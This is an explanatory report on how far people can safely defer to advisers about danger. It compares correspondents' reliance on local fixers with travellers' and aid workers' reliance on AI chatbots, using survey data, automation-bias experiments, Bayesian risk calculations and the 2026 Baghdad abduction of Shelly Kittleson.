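# Deferring to an adviser about danger: what foreign correspondents' reliance on fixers shows about reliance on AI advice in unfamiliar places

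## Fixers, AI advisers and what it means to defer

A fixer is a local person, often a journalist, whom a visiting journalist pays to interpret, guide and arrange access. The work ranges from booking a driver to talking a camera crew out of a police station. In the Global Investigative Journalism Network's guide *What Every Fixer Should Know Before Supporting an Investigative Reporting Assignment*, Beauregard Tromp, who convenes the African Investigative Journalism Conference, says that a good fixer lets a reporter "land at the airport and get straight to work". Fixers also judge danger when they choose the road, decide how long a crew can stay at a market, and say when to leave.

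People now put similar questions to AI systems, mostly to the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. A hiker asks about a route up a mountain she has never seen, or an aid worker asks about a town he has to drive through. Like the correspondent, they have to decide whether to act on a judgement they cannot check, and a mistake may injure or kill them. Correspondents have faced this decision for decades, so their experience may help show when such deference is safe.

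In what follows, an adviser is the fixer or AI system that supplies the judgement of risk. The judgement can be a reassurance (this step is safe enough to take) or a warning (do not go, or leave now).

### Why correspondents leave danger to the fixer

Most signs of danger are departures from what is normal in a place, and a visitor does not know what is normal. A shuttered market may mean a holiday or an expected attack. The men at a roadblock may be police or impostors in police uniforms, and a visitor working through an interpreter won't notice an accent that would give them away to a local. The visitor can ask a passer-by, but only through the fixer. A fixer from the capital may also lack local knowledge in the provinces and need a second fixer there.

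Danger makes foreign correspondents more dependent on fixers. In *“Fixing” the Journalist-Fixer Relationship*, Plaut and Klein trace much of the modern reliance on fixers to Iraq after the 2003 invasion, when armed groups began to target journalists. As the danger grew, correspondents could see less for themselves. Many British, Australian and American companies closed their bureaus there and relied on freelancers and Iraqi staff, whom the former CNN executive Eason Jordan called "the eyes and ears of foreign correspondents."

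Shayna Plaut, a human-rights scholar, and Peter Klein, a television journalist who founded the non-profit Global Reporting Centre, conducted the largest study of journalists' work with fixers. They collected 450 responses from 70 countries through an anonymous, twenty-question online survey, then interviewed 35 people from 20 countries. Respondents identified themselves as journalists, fixers or both.

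Plaut and Klein shared the survey link through journalists' forums, social media and their own contacts, and anyone who saw it could answer, so the sample was self-selected. They don't claim that the results generalise. Few people in Latin America or East Asia responded, and most of the journalists worked for US and Canadian media. No fixer from the Arab world answered, which is an awkward gap because the study's own history of fixing starts in Iraq.

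Plaut and Klein found that journalists deferred to fixers more on safety than on anything else. They based this finding on their reading of the survey and interviews together, and give no percentage for it. Every journalist they interviewed, and some of the fixers, had a story of avoiding or escaping trouble thanks to a fixer's guidance. Laurie Few, an executive producer, had sent a crew to Puerto Peñasco in Mexico to pursue someone she loosely called a bad guy. Someone began following the crew, the police took them in, and the fixer negotiated for them.

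The survey also asked about danger to the fixers themselves. Among journalists, 70.6% believed they had never placed a fixer in immediate danger, while 56% of fixers said they had never been placed in it. Some fixers may have remembered risks that journalists did not, but the survey was anonymous and did not pair journalists with the fixers they had hired, so the two percentages can differ without anyone misremembering.

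Worse, two accounts of the same study contradict each other on the 56%. In *“Fixing” the Journalist-Fixer Relationship*, a summary for working journalists in Nieman Reports, Klein and Plaut write that 56% of fixers were "always or often" put in danger, which is close to the opposite of what the academic paper reports. The academic paper's version fits better with its other finding, that security was not a major concern for the fixers who took part, but the figure is too unreliable to use as evidence. Neither version measures how often fixers judge danger correctly.

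Journalists were much less willing to defer about the story. In the survey, 38% of them said they never relied on fixers for editorial guidance, while 45% of fixers said journalists always did. And 78% of fixers said they had challenged the focus of a piece, while 44% of journalists remembered a challenge. People can follow an adviser a good deal without noticing, since a fixer who picks the interviewees has shaped the story before anyone discusses it. The same is probably true of danger. A fixer who takes a longer road without mentioning it has made a judgement about risk that the correspondent never hears, so journalists' own accounts may well understate how often they defer.

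### Who asks AI systems about danger

The clearest cases of people relying on AI advice about danger come from mountains. On August 29, 2026, three novice hikers camped at about 8,400 feet on Mount Shasta, a 14,179-foot peak in northern California. They set out at around 3 a.m. the next day and reached the summit at about 7 p.m., seven hours after the recommended turnaround time. They lost the route in the dark, one of them injured a knee, and they spent the night in a steep canyon before climbing rangers found them. KTVU's *Hikers who used AI to plan trip had to be rescued* (2026) reports that the men told a sheriff's deputy they had relied heavily on Google's Gemini for the route and the supplies. Authorities said Gemini had advised them to pack less food and water than they needed.

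By the official account, then, the advice on supplies was wrong. Bad advice may also explain the late summit, but KTVU does not report whether the men asked Gemini about a turnaround time, or whether they knew the rule and kept climbing anyway.

Similar reports have come from elsewhere. OECD's *AI Route Guidance Leads Tourists into Danger in Polish Tatra Mountains* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that a helicopter crew lifted two Lithuanian tourists out of climbing terrain in July 2026 after the tourists had followed AI route advice. In the spring of 2025, rescuers near Vancouver carried boots up to two hikers who had walked into snow in flat-soled sneakers. The pair had planned their trip with both ChatGPT and Google Maps, according to Futurism's *Wrong Trail*, so the chatbot was only one of their two sources of advice.

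It is harder to establish how common such use is among travellers. Global Rescue, a company that sells rescue and evacuation memberships, surveyed experienced international travellers in 2026. In March, 36% expected to use AI to plan a trip abroad, and three months later the figure was 51%. Nearly 60% trusted what AI told them about travel only after checking it elsewhere, 6% mostly trusted it unchecked, and a quarter did not trust it at all. More than a quarter had come across wrong or outdated information. The company has a commercial interest in travellers doubting AI. Its questions also covered hotels and visas as well as safety, so the 51% does not measure how many people ask a chatbot whether a place is dangerous.

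Aid workers use AI even more. Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence?* (2026) reports a January 2026 survey, conducted with a partner organisation, of 1,729 aid workers in more than 120 countries. It found that 95.3% had used AI tools for work, while 23.3% reported that their organisation had a formal AI policy. Among local organisations, whose staff were the heaviest daily users, 13% had a policy. These respondents also selected themselves. Their main uses were writing, research and translation, and the report gives no figure for security advice. An earlier round, Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence in 2025* (2025), lists "risk and needs assessment" among the uses that aid workers wanted to expand, but in aid work that phrase usually refers to the population in need, not to staff on the road.

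Closer evidence comes from Sudan. For *Responsible GenAI Use During Active Armed Conflict*, Ali, Lee and colleagues (2026) surveyed 89 and interviewed 15 volunteers of the Emergency Response Rooms, a network of neighbourhood groups that deliver food and medical aid during the war. Of the 89, 49 used generative AI in this work, 30 did not, and 10 were unsure. For some volunteers, even carrying a phone was a risk. Volunteers turned to AI when the fighting had made human experts difficult or dangerous to reach, so it was most useful where they were least able to check its answers.

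These volunteers, however, are locals, so their situation is the reverse of the correspondent's. They know the streets but lack access to, for example, a doctor. They did not leave judgements about the streets to AI. Interviewees cautioned that AI alone could not establish local conditions that change quickly, and some users had colleagues with local knowledge check its output. An outsider who asks the same model about the same streets does not have this check unless he hires a fixer.

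In May 2026 two press-freedom organisations launched JESS, a chatbot that gives journalists safety advice. It answers questions and takes journalists through a structured risk assessment that ends in a written safety plan, according to Newmark J-School's *New AI Safety Tool expands critical safety guidance for journalists and editors* (2026). Mike Christie, a former head of safety at Reuters, developed its knowledge base. The designers tried to limit invented answers by restricting JESS to a fixed set of safety documents and having it link to them.

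CJR's *Your Job Is (More) Safe with JESS* (2026) reports that testers liked JESS, with reservations. One found the amount of advice overwhelming and some of it off the mark. Martin Shelton of the Freedom of the Press Foundation found that some key digital security material was out of date, and the team corrected it. Kate Ortega of Business Insider would consider using JESS, but thought the possible harms were varied and bad enough that "you need a brain." At launch, JESS covered only the United States, with a global version planned for later in 2026. It also does a different job from a fixer, since it can remind a photographer about eye protection at a protest but can't see what is happening on the street.

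There is little evidence about journalists abroad who ask a general chatbot about physical danger, beyond a few loosely related individual accounts. One Jordanian journalist, for example, told Al Jazeera Journalism Review that she used ChatGPT to improve her digital safety, but that is a different risk and she was not a visitor. The comparison between fixers and AI advisers therefore rests mainly on evidence from travellers, aid workers and laboratory participants, with almost none from correspondents who have used both.

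### Trust, reliance and deference

Researchers who study how people use AI advice distinguish trust from reliance, though the words are often used interchangeably. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, explains why. Trust is an attitude, the belief that an adviser will help when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is behaviour, the act of taking the advice, which an observer can record. A traveller may express little trust in a chatbot and still follow its itinerary, and a correspondent may distrust the only interpreter in town but ride with him because there is no other way to get to the interview.

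Deference is a narrower kind of reliance, in which a person acts on an adviser's judgement in place of their own. A correspondent who asks her fixer where shells landed last week, and then decides for herself whether to go, relies on him for facts without deferring. She defers when he says it is time to leave and she gets into the car without knowing why.

People can over-rely on a fixer or an AI adviser by following advice that is wrong, or under-rely by rejecting advice that is right. A correspondent may die after following a mistaken reassurance or rejecting a sound warning, but one who follows a mistaken warning usually just loses a story.

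Outside a laboratory, it is often hard to tell whether someone has relied on advice too much or too little. Emmanuel Dogbevi, a Ghanaian editor who has worked as a fixer for years, told GIJN about a colleague who quit a project after foreign reporters ignored his warning not to enter a dangerous forest. Dogbevi thinks they should have listened. This may have been under-reliance, but he doesn't say what happened to anyone in the forest. Fixers do misjudge danger. Dogbevi was once detained while filming near an industrial site, and he concedes that his risk assessment had not been good enough. A reporter who trusted that assessment would have been over-relying on him, even though he was competent and honest.

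To avoid both errors, a person needs discrimination, the ability to tell an adviser's right advice from its wrong advice in each case. A good overall result does not prove that someone has this ability. If an adviser is right nine times in ten, a client who always follows it will also be right nine times in ten, without ever judging which advice is right.

To get around this, Raees and Papangelis explain, about half of the experiments in their review look at cases in which the person's first answer and the advice disagree and one of them is correct. Two measures come out of this:

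- Relative AI reliance starts from the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the advice was right. It is the share of them in which the person switched.
- Relative self-reliance starts from the cases in which the person was right at first and the advice was wrong. It is the share of them in which the person held firm.

The client who always follows scores a perfect 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance.

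### Automation bias and the meaning of silence

When the adviser is a machine, over-reliance is often automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system's output, or the lack of a warning from it, without looking at other evidence. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka developed the idea in the 1990s in research on pilots and automated cockpit aids. They distinguished errors of commission, in which people act on a wrong output, from errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the system did not flag it.

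According to the OECD, the tourists in the Tatra Mountains made an error of commission. Errors of omission are harder to notice because nothing appears on the screen. A system that helps aid agencies track violence shows how much can be left out. In *Operationalizing AI for Good*, Abilov, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a classifier they built for Insecurity Insight, an organisation that reports on attacks affecting aid work, schools and health care. The classifier scans news articles and passes the relevant ones to human experts.

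The team had to choose how readily the classifier should flag an article. A sensitive setting would catch 85% of the relevant English articles, but the experts would have to review an estimated 951 articles a week instead of 46, which was more than they could read. Insecurity Insight and the developers chose a strict setting instead. About 90% of the articles flagged at that setting were relevant, but the classifier caught only about 40% of the relevant ones, so most of them never reached a human reader.

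This was a sensible choice. Abilov and colleagues report that the new system surfaced 3.6 times as many confirmed relevant articles as the old one, because it also drew on far more news sources. Missing an article also doesn't always mean missing an attack, since several outlets may cover the same event. But a manager who saw no alert for a district and assumed it was calm would be making an error of omission, and a strict setting makes such errors easier to make. The classifier was nearly useless for one category, food security, after deployment, which the developers traced to inconsistent labelling by the people who prepared and checked the data.

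A fixer in the passenger seat sees the same road as the correspondent, so if he says nothing at a roadblock, that is weak evidence that the roadblock is ordinary. Someone who consulted a chatbot at the hotel the night before can't infer anything from its silence the next morning, because it isn't monitoring the road.

### How far advice moves a person

Reliance comes in degrees, and experimenters who ask for numerical estimates measure it with the weight of advice:

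$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Say a correspondent puts the chance of trouble on a road at 10%. Her fixer puts it at 50%, and she settles on 40%. The weight of advice is (40 − 10) / (50 − 10) = 0.75, so she has moved three quarters of the way towards his estimate. The weight would be 0 if she had ignored him and 1 if she had adopted his figure.

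The weight measures only how far the correspondent moves toward the fixer's estimate. A weight of 0.75 is good if the fixer is right and over-reliance if he is badly wrong. A different weight also doesn't always lead to a different decision. If this correspondent refuses any road with more than a 30% chance of trouble, she stays at the hotel whether the weight is 0.75 or 1.

The formula also needs a first estimate that differs from the advice. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, partly because most measures of appropriate reliance require that first answer. Someone who lands in an unfamiliar country may have no meaningful first estimate. If the fixer's figure is the only one they have, relying on it is complete deference, and the formula works least well in that case.

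### Missing trips and low stakes

According to Nieman Reports, fixers come "out of the shadows" only on the rare occasions when they are arrested, kidnapped or killed. The public knows of Tahir Ludin, a local journalist, largely because the Taliban kidnapped him in 2008 with the American reporter David Rohde and their driver. Nobody records the trips on which a fixer called a road safe and the crew returned safely, so we can't calculate how often such reassurances prove wrong. Ten disasters after a reassurance would be damning if they came from a hundred trips, but might be an excellent record if they came from a hundred thousand.

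Stories that end well have the opposite defect. When a crew leaves because the fixer says so and nothing happens to them, they credit him with saving them. He may have, but by leaving they gave up the chance to find out. It is nearly impossible to tell whether a warning was right once people have obeyed it, so a nervous fixer and a perceptive one can earn the same gratitude. Reports of AI advice gone wrong also don't show how often such advice fails, because a mountain rescue team meets the hikers who call for help and has no reason to hear from those who asked a chatbot the same question and walked home safely.

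Experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter knows the right answer and counts every case, but they are less realistic. Of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 used lay people or crowd workers (people paid to do small online tasks), and seven used a simulated AI. Many of the tasks concerned education, business or leisure, and most had a fixed right answer that participants could accept or reject. Most studies looked at single encounters, whereas a correspondent's reliance on a fixer builds up over weeks. A participant who accepts bad advice in such a task typically loses at most a small bonus.

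It is unclear which way this distorts the results. Raees and Papangelis cite evidence that people over-rely on AI less when a correct answer matters more to them, which suggests that laboratory figures overstate the problem for someone whose life is at risk. They also cite evidence that people rely more on AI when they lack expertise, especially as the task grows more complex, which suggests that the figures understate it. A correspondent on an unknown road has a lot at stake and very little expertise, and no experiment in the review tested that combination on a real road.

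## How much a reassurance or a warning should change a decision

A fixer tells a correspondent that the road to a market town is safe enough today. She can't check, so if she goes, she is deferring to him. To be justified in going, she needs five things to be true:

1. He judges this danger better than she does.
2. He is telling her what he believes.
3. Nobody who wishes her harm has misled him or taken control of him.
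4. She has grounds for believing the first three.
5. The risk that remains after his reassurance is below the risk she will accept.

The same argument applies to an AI adviser. The second premise then means that the chatbot gives its best estimate, without shifting it towards what the user hopes to hear.

Nearly any resident judges the road better than someone who landed yesterday, but some residents are still wrong far too often to trust with a life, so the argument also needs a premise about the remaining risk. It needs the fourth premise because a correspondent who hires the first man she meets in a hotel lobby may get an excellent fixer by luck, and her next choice may be worse.

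### The risk left after a reassurance

Suppose an adviser warns against 80% of the trips that would end badly and reassures the traveler about 80% of those that would end well. These figures are invented because nobody keeps the records needed to calculate real ones. The other 20% in each case covers every kind of error, including lies.

In a place where the base rate (the share of trips that would end badly without advice) is 2%, 20 of 1,000 trips would end badly. The adviser warns on 16 of these and reassures on 4. Of the 980 safe trips, the adviser reassures on 784 and warns on 196. So 4 of the 788 reassurances are wrong, which puts the risk after a reassurance at about 0.5%. Of the 212 warnings, 16 are right, so the risk after a warning is about 7.5%.

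This is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. If *b* is the base rate, *w* the share of dangerous trips on which the adviser warns, and *r* the share of safe trips on which the adviser reassures, then:

$$\text{risk after a reassurance} = \frac{b(1-w)}{b(1-w) + (1-b)r}$$

$$\text{risk after a warning} = \frac{bw}{bw + (1-b)(1-r)}$$

The same adviser in a more dangerous place gives very different results:

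| Base rate | Risk after a reassurance | Risk after a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | about 0.5% | about 7.5% |
| 20% | about 5.9% | 50% |

To decide, the correspondent also needs a limit on the risk she will accept. Suppose she considers the harm 50 times as bad as the story is good. A trip with risk *p* is then worth taking only if 50*p* is less than 1 − *p*, so her limit is 1 in 51, or about 2%.

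The base rate in the first of the two places is already about 2%, so she could either go or stay, and her decision should depend on what the adviser says. In the second, a reassurance cuts the risk by more than two thirds but still leaves it at three times her limit, so she should stay at the hotel there even if she trusts the adviser completely.

With this 2% limit, the adviser can change her decision only where the base rate is between about 0.5% and 7.4%. In a safer place, the risk stays under 2% even after a warning, and in a more dangerous one it stays over 2% even after a reassurance. (A second adviser can widen the range if the two don't make the same mistakes.) So she needs a rough idea of how dangerous the place is before she can use the adviser's answer, and a newcomer may have to get that from the adviser too.

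The limit is also a matter of judgement. Someone who considers death 1,000 times as bad as the story is good has a limit of about 0.1%, and a reassurance doesn't bring the risk below that in either place.

### Why a warning needs less support

It can make sense to obey warnings that are nearly always wrong, because obeying a wrong warning usually means losing only a story, while trusting a wrong reassurance can get someone killed. In the 2% example, 196 of the 212 warnings are false, about 92%. Obeying all of them gives up 196 stories and prevents 16 disasters. If one disaster is as bad as losing 50 stories, those 16 are as bad as losing 800.

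A correspondent also has less need to check the motives behind a warning than those behind a reassurance. If a fixer invents a threat because he wants the afternoon off, she misses an interview, but if he hides a real one because he wants the day's pay, she may be killed. She can therefore sensibly turn around because a stranger at a petrol station warns her of danger, though she would be foolish to drive on because the same stranger told her the road was safe.

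However, a crew that heeds a warning and leaves a town in a hurry may drive into worse danger than it left. When officials urge residents to evacuate before a storm, residents mention dangers on the highway, the cost of travel and looting, according to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015). When both leaving and staying are risky, the correspondent has to compare the two risks, and a warning about only one of them isn't enough to decide.

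### Compliance, reliance and false alarms

In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), Meyer drew a related distinction between two responses to a warning system. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance is doing nothing while it is silent. So far, this report has used "reliance" more broadly, to mean taking any kind of advice. In Meyer's terms, a correspondent complies when she leaves because her fixer tells her to. She relies when she carries on because he has called the road safe or has said nothing about it.

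In principle, whether to comply with a warning should depend on how often the adviser's warnings are right, and whether to rely on a reassurance should depend on how often the reassurances are right. False alarms are a reason to doubt the warnings but not the reassurances. They may even be a reason to trust the reassurances more, because an adviser who warns at the slightest sign rarely misses a real danger.

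An adviser can make its reassurances safer by warning more often, even if it knows no more about the place. An adviser who warns on 96% of dangerous trips and half of safe ones is, by the usual statistical measure, about as good at telling the two apart as the 80% adviser, but more cautious. If 20% of trips are dangerous, the risk after a reassurance falls from 5.9% with the 80% adviser to just under 2% with the cautious one, so a reassurance can now make a trip acceptable when the 80% adviser's could not. However, the cautious adviser warns on 592 of every 1,000 trips, and 400 of those warnings are false.

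Experiments suggest that people would not treat this adviser as they should. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students do two tasks at once in 80 trials of 30 seconds each. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a hard-to-read gauge, and pressed a key when the gauge left its safe range. This failure occurred in half of the trials. One group had no help. A second had a perfect spoken alarm. A third had an alarm that caught every failure but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. A fourth had an alarm that never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew in advance which kind of mistake to expect.

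Students whose alarm tended to miss failures still responded quickly when it sounded, in 0.37 seconds on average, about as fast as those with a perfect alarm (0.41 seconds). Students whose alarm was prone to false alarms took 1.69 seconds to react to a real failure, longer than students with no alarm (0.91 seconds). They still agreed with 93% of the correct alarms, so Dixon and colleagues infer that these students were checking the gauge before responding. They also accepted 35% of the false alarms.

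False alarms also weakened reliance, which made no sense in this task because the third group's alarm missed nothing. The students could have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. Their joystick work got worse even in the quiet periods, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge.

Each of these alarms made only one kind of mistake, so Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler tested alarms that made both kinds in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning Task* (2012). Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images, as a baggage screener looks for a weapon. Before each image, a red light signalled a threat or a green light signalled none. The green light is an explicit reassurance, which makes this experiment closer to a fixer's work than the gauge experiment.

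For half of the students, Wiczorek and colleagues kept the green light right 90% of the time and varied only how often the red light was right. These students relied on the green light when red was right 95% of the time, but showed no reliance on it when red was right 75% of the time. For the other half, the researchers varied how often green was right, which made no measurable difference to how much the students complied with red. Students in all four conditions would have done better by simply following the lights.

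If correspondents react in the same way, a cautious adviser's false warnings make them slower to obey its true ones and less willing to trust its reassurances, even though those reassurances deserve trust. A fixer who often turns the car around may find that his client no longer believes him when he says a road is fine.

The comparison has limits. Both experiments included a real danger in half the trials, so even the worst alarm was right more than half the times it sounded. In the 2% example, a good adviser's warnings are right about one time in thirteen, so people should tire of them faster. On the other hand, the students lost only points, and they saw after every trial whether they had been right, whereas a correspondent who obeys a warning seldom finds out.

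### Shelly Kittleson in Baghdad

Always obeying a warning is an appealing rule, because a wrong reassurance can lead to serious harm. The abduction of Shelly Kittleson, an American freelance journalist, is a strong argument for the rule, but it also shows why people break it.

Kittleson had covered the Middle East for more than a decade and spoke Arabic. In March 2026 the United States and Israel were at war with Iran, and Iran-backed militias in Iraq were attacking American targets. On March 9 Iraqi officers turned her back at a crossing from Syria. According to people she phoned that day, the officers had cited kidnapping threats (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Reporter who was kidnapped in Baghdad was known for pursuing gutsy, low-budget assignments*, 2026). An adviser to Iraq's prime minister said instead that she was turned back because she lacked a press permit and because the war made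 entry dangerous (Associated Press story in Salina Post, *Officials*, 2026). She later entered the country through Jordan.

Iraqi intelligence told American officials of a specific militia threat to kidnap Kittleson, according to the same Associated Press story. Joel Simon writes in CJR's *Is Kidnapping Back?* (2026) that the FBI warned her she could be kidnapped or killed. Her emergency contact, the security analyst Alex Plitsas, told CBS News (*American journalist Shelly Kittleson kidnapped in Iraq*) that officials had said her name was on a list held by Kataib Hezbollah, one of these militias. A US official said the warnings continued until the night before the abduction. She may have received another about an hour before she disappeared. A friend told CPJ, in its case record *Shelly Kittleson*, that the two were sitting together then when the US embassy phoned with a warning.

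On March 31 two men forced a US journalist into a car on a busy street in central Baghdad. Her captors beat her, broke several of her ribs, and released her about a week later. In August an Iraqi court sentenced a militiaman to 15 years over the kidnapping, according to Mahmoud (2026), *Iraqi court sentences militiaman to 15 years over kidnapping of US journalist*.

Kittleson had reasons for staying. Militias had stopped her at checkpoints before, and she had always talked her way out. "They will not hurt me," she told a friend that afternoon, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. An Iraqi family she planned to stay with had promised to keep her safe, so she had a reassurance from people she knew as well as the warnings from officials. In an essay for The Atlantic, summarised in TMJ4's *Wisconsin-native journalist Shelly Kittleson described her time in captivity*, she wrote that she had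 heard such warnings for years and that none had been followed by an attempt.

This is an example of the first objection to the rule, that false alarms wear out attention. But a run of false alarms is weaker evidence than it feels. Where the base rate is 2%, ten warnings in a row from the 80% adviser would all be false about 46% of the time. If the adviser's warnings meant nothing, all ten would be false about 82% of the time. Ten false alarms should therefore a little less than double the odds that the warnings are worthless. Thirty would multiply those odds by nearly six, and one colleague says that Kittleson had received threats dozens of times. However, those threats and warnings presumably came from many people, and a bad record for one source is little evidence about another.

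More importantly, most of her quiet years came before this war. If the war had raised the base rate from 2% to 20%, a warning from the same adviser, with the same skill, would have meant a 50% risk instead of 7.5%. The warning was also unusually specific, naming both her and the group.

The risk looks tiny if one counts only past abductions of American journalists, but not if one counts those of any foreigner Kataib Hezbollah might want. CPJ lists no abduction of an American journalist anywhere between Steven Sotloff's in Syria in 2013 and hers. But very few American journalists were still working in Iraq, so there were few to kidnap. The militia had also seized Elizabeth Tsurkov, a Russian-Israeli graduate student, in Baghdad in 2023 and held her for more than two years.

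The FBI's warning did lead Kittleson to phone Plitsas and make him her point of contact. When she missed a check-in on March 31, he searched online, found video of the abduction and began calling officials in Washington. CJR suggests that her call to him may have saved her life. Taking a precaution against a threat she apparently thought unlikely was a sensible response to a doubtful warning, though it helped only after she had been abducted.

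### Could anyone report a war and obey every warning?

The other objection to the rule is that it would end reporting from wars. Two days before the abduction, the US embassy told all Americans to leave Iraq. If every American reporter had obeyed, only Iraqi reporters and those from other countries would have been left to cover the war. The rule would also let anyone able to make a threat drive reporters out. In 2015 Ned Parker, the Reuters bureau chief in Baghdad, left Iraq after death threats over a report on abuses by Shiite paramilitary forces, according to Connecticut Public (2015). He may well have been right to go, but if threats always worked, armed groups could choose which of their actions foreign reporters saw.

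Plitsas, unhappy with coverage suggesting that Kittleson had been reckless, defended her by calling her work a "service for the world" and a tolerance for risk a "journalistic necessity". Kiran Nazish, who leads the Coalition for Women in Journalism, instead defended Kittleson's judgement. She writes in CJR's *Shelly Kittleson’s Abduction, Before and After* (2026) that Kittleson had weighed her options, dropped stories that seemed too dangerous, and completed another hostile-environment course only weeks before.

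These are different defences. Plitsas's concerns the fifth premise, the limit, which is largely up to the journalist. She can work out what a given limit implies about how she weighs the harm against the story. Going ahead at a risk of 7.5% makes sense only if she considers the harm no more than about 12 times as bad as the story is good. At 50%, she would have to consider the harm no worse than the story is good. Some people may honestly hold such a view about a war that few others are covering.

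But Kittleson seems to have doubted the warning rather than accepted a high risk. CBS News reports that she thought the information was probably false, and after her release she told CNN that she had not taken the warning seriously because she had received similar ones before, according to Ynet's *Shelly Kittleson says she was beaten by captors in Iraq*. That is a judgement about the adviser, and it relies on Nazish's defence. Nazish knows Kittleson well, but Kittleson could not have learned through training and care what American and Iraqi intelligence knew about this militia's plans, so the officials were better placed to judge that. The abduction doesn't prove that Kittleson judged badly, since an unlikely threat sometimes comes true. But her reason was weak, because the failure of earlier warnings to come true was little evidence about this one.

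The objection about war reporting applies most strongly to blanket warnings. An embassy that tells all its citizens to leave a country for the whole of a war gives the same advice before safe trips as before dangerous ones. A newcomer may learn from its alert that the country is dangerous in general, but not which of two roads is safer. A chatbot that attached the same caution to every question about Iraq would be equally unhelpful.

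A warning that names a person, a road or an hour is different because the correspondent can usually obey it and still cover the war, often by moving hotels, cancelling one meeting or leaving for a week. Obeying such a warning is a good default, and some teams go further and let any member call off a trip. Someone who overrides a specific warning should have evidence about that particular threat, such as a reliable report that the men behind it have left the city.

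## Whether the adviser knows the place

A correspondent who defers to a fixer needs him to judge the danger in front of her better than she does. Most fixers know their country far better than any visitor, but the danger is usually specific to one road on one day. A fixer who knows every street in Kabul may know very little about a valley three provinces away. AI advisers have a similar problem, which is harder to notice because a chatbot answers with the same ease about any place.

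### Fixers who hire fixers

For *‘Fixers’ as journalists*, Pendry (2025) interviewed 17 current and former Afghan fixers. The interviews were mostly by video and lasted from 47 minutes to more than two hours. He met 12 of the fixers through one fixer in Kabul, four through Twitter and one through a Facebook group where fixers look for work. All were men. Ten lived in Kabul, and seven had left Afghanistan because they feared the Taliban.

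Foreign reporters arriving in Afghanistan usually turned first to the English-speaking fixers in Kabul. The country has 34 provinces that differ in language, accent and tribal custom, and the Kabul fixers often had no contacts in the province where the story was. "You have to have fixers who have [their own] fixers," one interviewee told Pendry. Journalists in the provinces had the contacts but spoke little or no English, so the Kabul fixers routinely hired them.

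The chain can be longer. A man whom Pendry calls TF, who worked in construction, described himself as a "fixer of a fixer". Fixers asked him to find sources in remote places. He usually didn't know any, but he had relatives there who did. When his home district was under siege, he phoned relatives and asked them to find someone willing to talk.

Pendry studied how fixers feel about their work. They told him mainly how they find sources and arrange permits, and he does not report how well they judge danger. But a Kabul fixer without contacts in a district can hardly learn about its roads except through the same chain, so judgements about danger probably travel along it too. Suppose a cousin tells TF that a road is quiet, TF tells the Kabul fixer, and the fixer tells the correspondent. She hears one man's judgement in good English, and may not learn that it came from a cousin who last drove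 the road on Tuesday and meant it was quiet for someone from his own tribe.

Doubts can disappear as advice is passed along, and this is most dangerous when a warning turns into a reassurance. If the 80% adviser from the earlier example is at the far end of the chain, and the people in between turn a quarter of his warnings into reassurances, the correspondent hears a warning before only 60% of dangerous trips. Where 2% of trips end badly, the risk after a reassurance rises from about 0.5% to nearly 1%. Where 20% end badly, it rises from 5.9% to 10.5%.

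The chain still has a great advantage because somebody at the far end lives there. TF's relatives could reach people in a besieged district that no visitor could safely enter. A fixer who says he has to phone someone is therefore often a better adviser than one who answers from his general knowledge of the country. The correspondent can ask him who supplied the judgement and when that person last used the road.

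She can also try to shorten the chain by working directly with someone who knows the area, but they may be unable to talk to each other. One Kabul fixer let clients choose between paying for both him and a local journalist to travel with them, or saving money by taking only the local journalist while he coordinated from Kabul. Two foreign journalists who hired a man in the Panjshir valley found that he knew only a couple of English greetings, and they went back to Kabul.

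Local knowledge also goes out of date. The seven men who left Afghanistan can still phone people there, but what they know first-hand about the roads dates from before they left. Visitors with long experience have the same problem. David Rohde, whom the Taliban kidnapped in 2008, feared that he had lost touch with the country.

Pendry found most of his interviewees through one fixer's contacts and could not watch any of them at work. But the practice also exists outside Afghanistan. When Pendry produced television news in Russia, his Moscow fixers regularly found a journalist in the region to set up the story, and sometimes left the work entirely to that journalist.

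### Countries that language models know less about

Language models learn mostly from text, much of it from the web, so they have learned most about the places people write most about. *WorldBench* (Moayeri and Feizi, 2024) tested 20 models on national statistics such as population and carbon emissions. Error rates were 1.5 times as high for countries in Sub-Saharan Africa as for countries in North America. The models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 2, are now obsolete.

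Newer models still have the gap. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 100 questions, mostly about population and health. It asked the same questions about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, in English and four languages spoken in Nigeria. In English, the models averaged 49% to 50% on the two Western countries and 20% on Nigeria. The three strongest (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6) scored 66% to 79% on the Western countries, but no model scored above 31% on Nigeria in any language.

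A model can fail on such a question because it handles the language badly or because it never learned the fact. On average, the models scored 9 points lower when the Nigerian questions were in Yorùbá rather than English, but 30 points lower on English questions about Nigeria than on English questions about the Western countries. When Afolabi and colleagues asked in a Nigerian language but let the models answer in English, accuracy barely changed. Most of the failures therefore came from missing facts, which better translation would not supply.

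Afolabi and colleagues then tested Claude Opus 5 on all 54 African countries. It correctly answered 98% of the questions about politics and 96% of those about culture, but only 26% of those about statistics. They suspect that the model learned so few official figures because these are mostly in tables inside PDF reports, while models train mainly on running prose.

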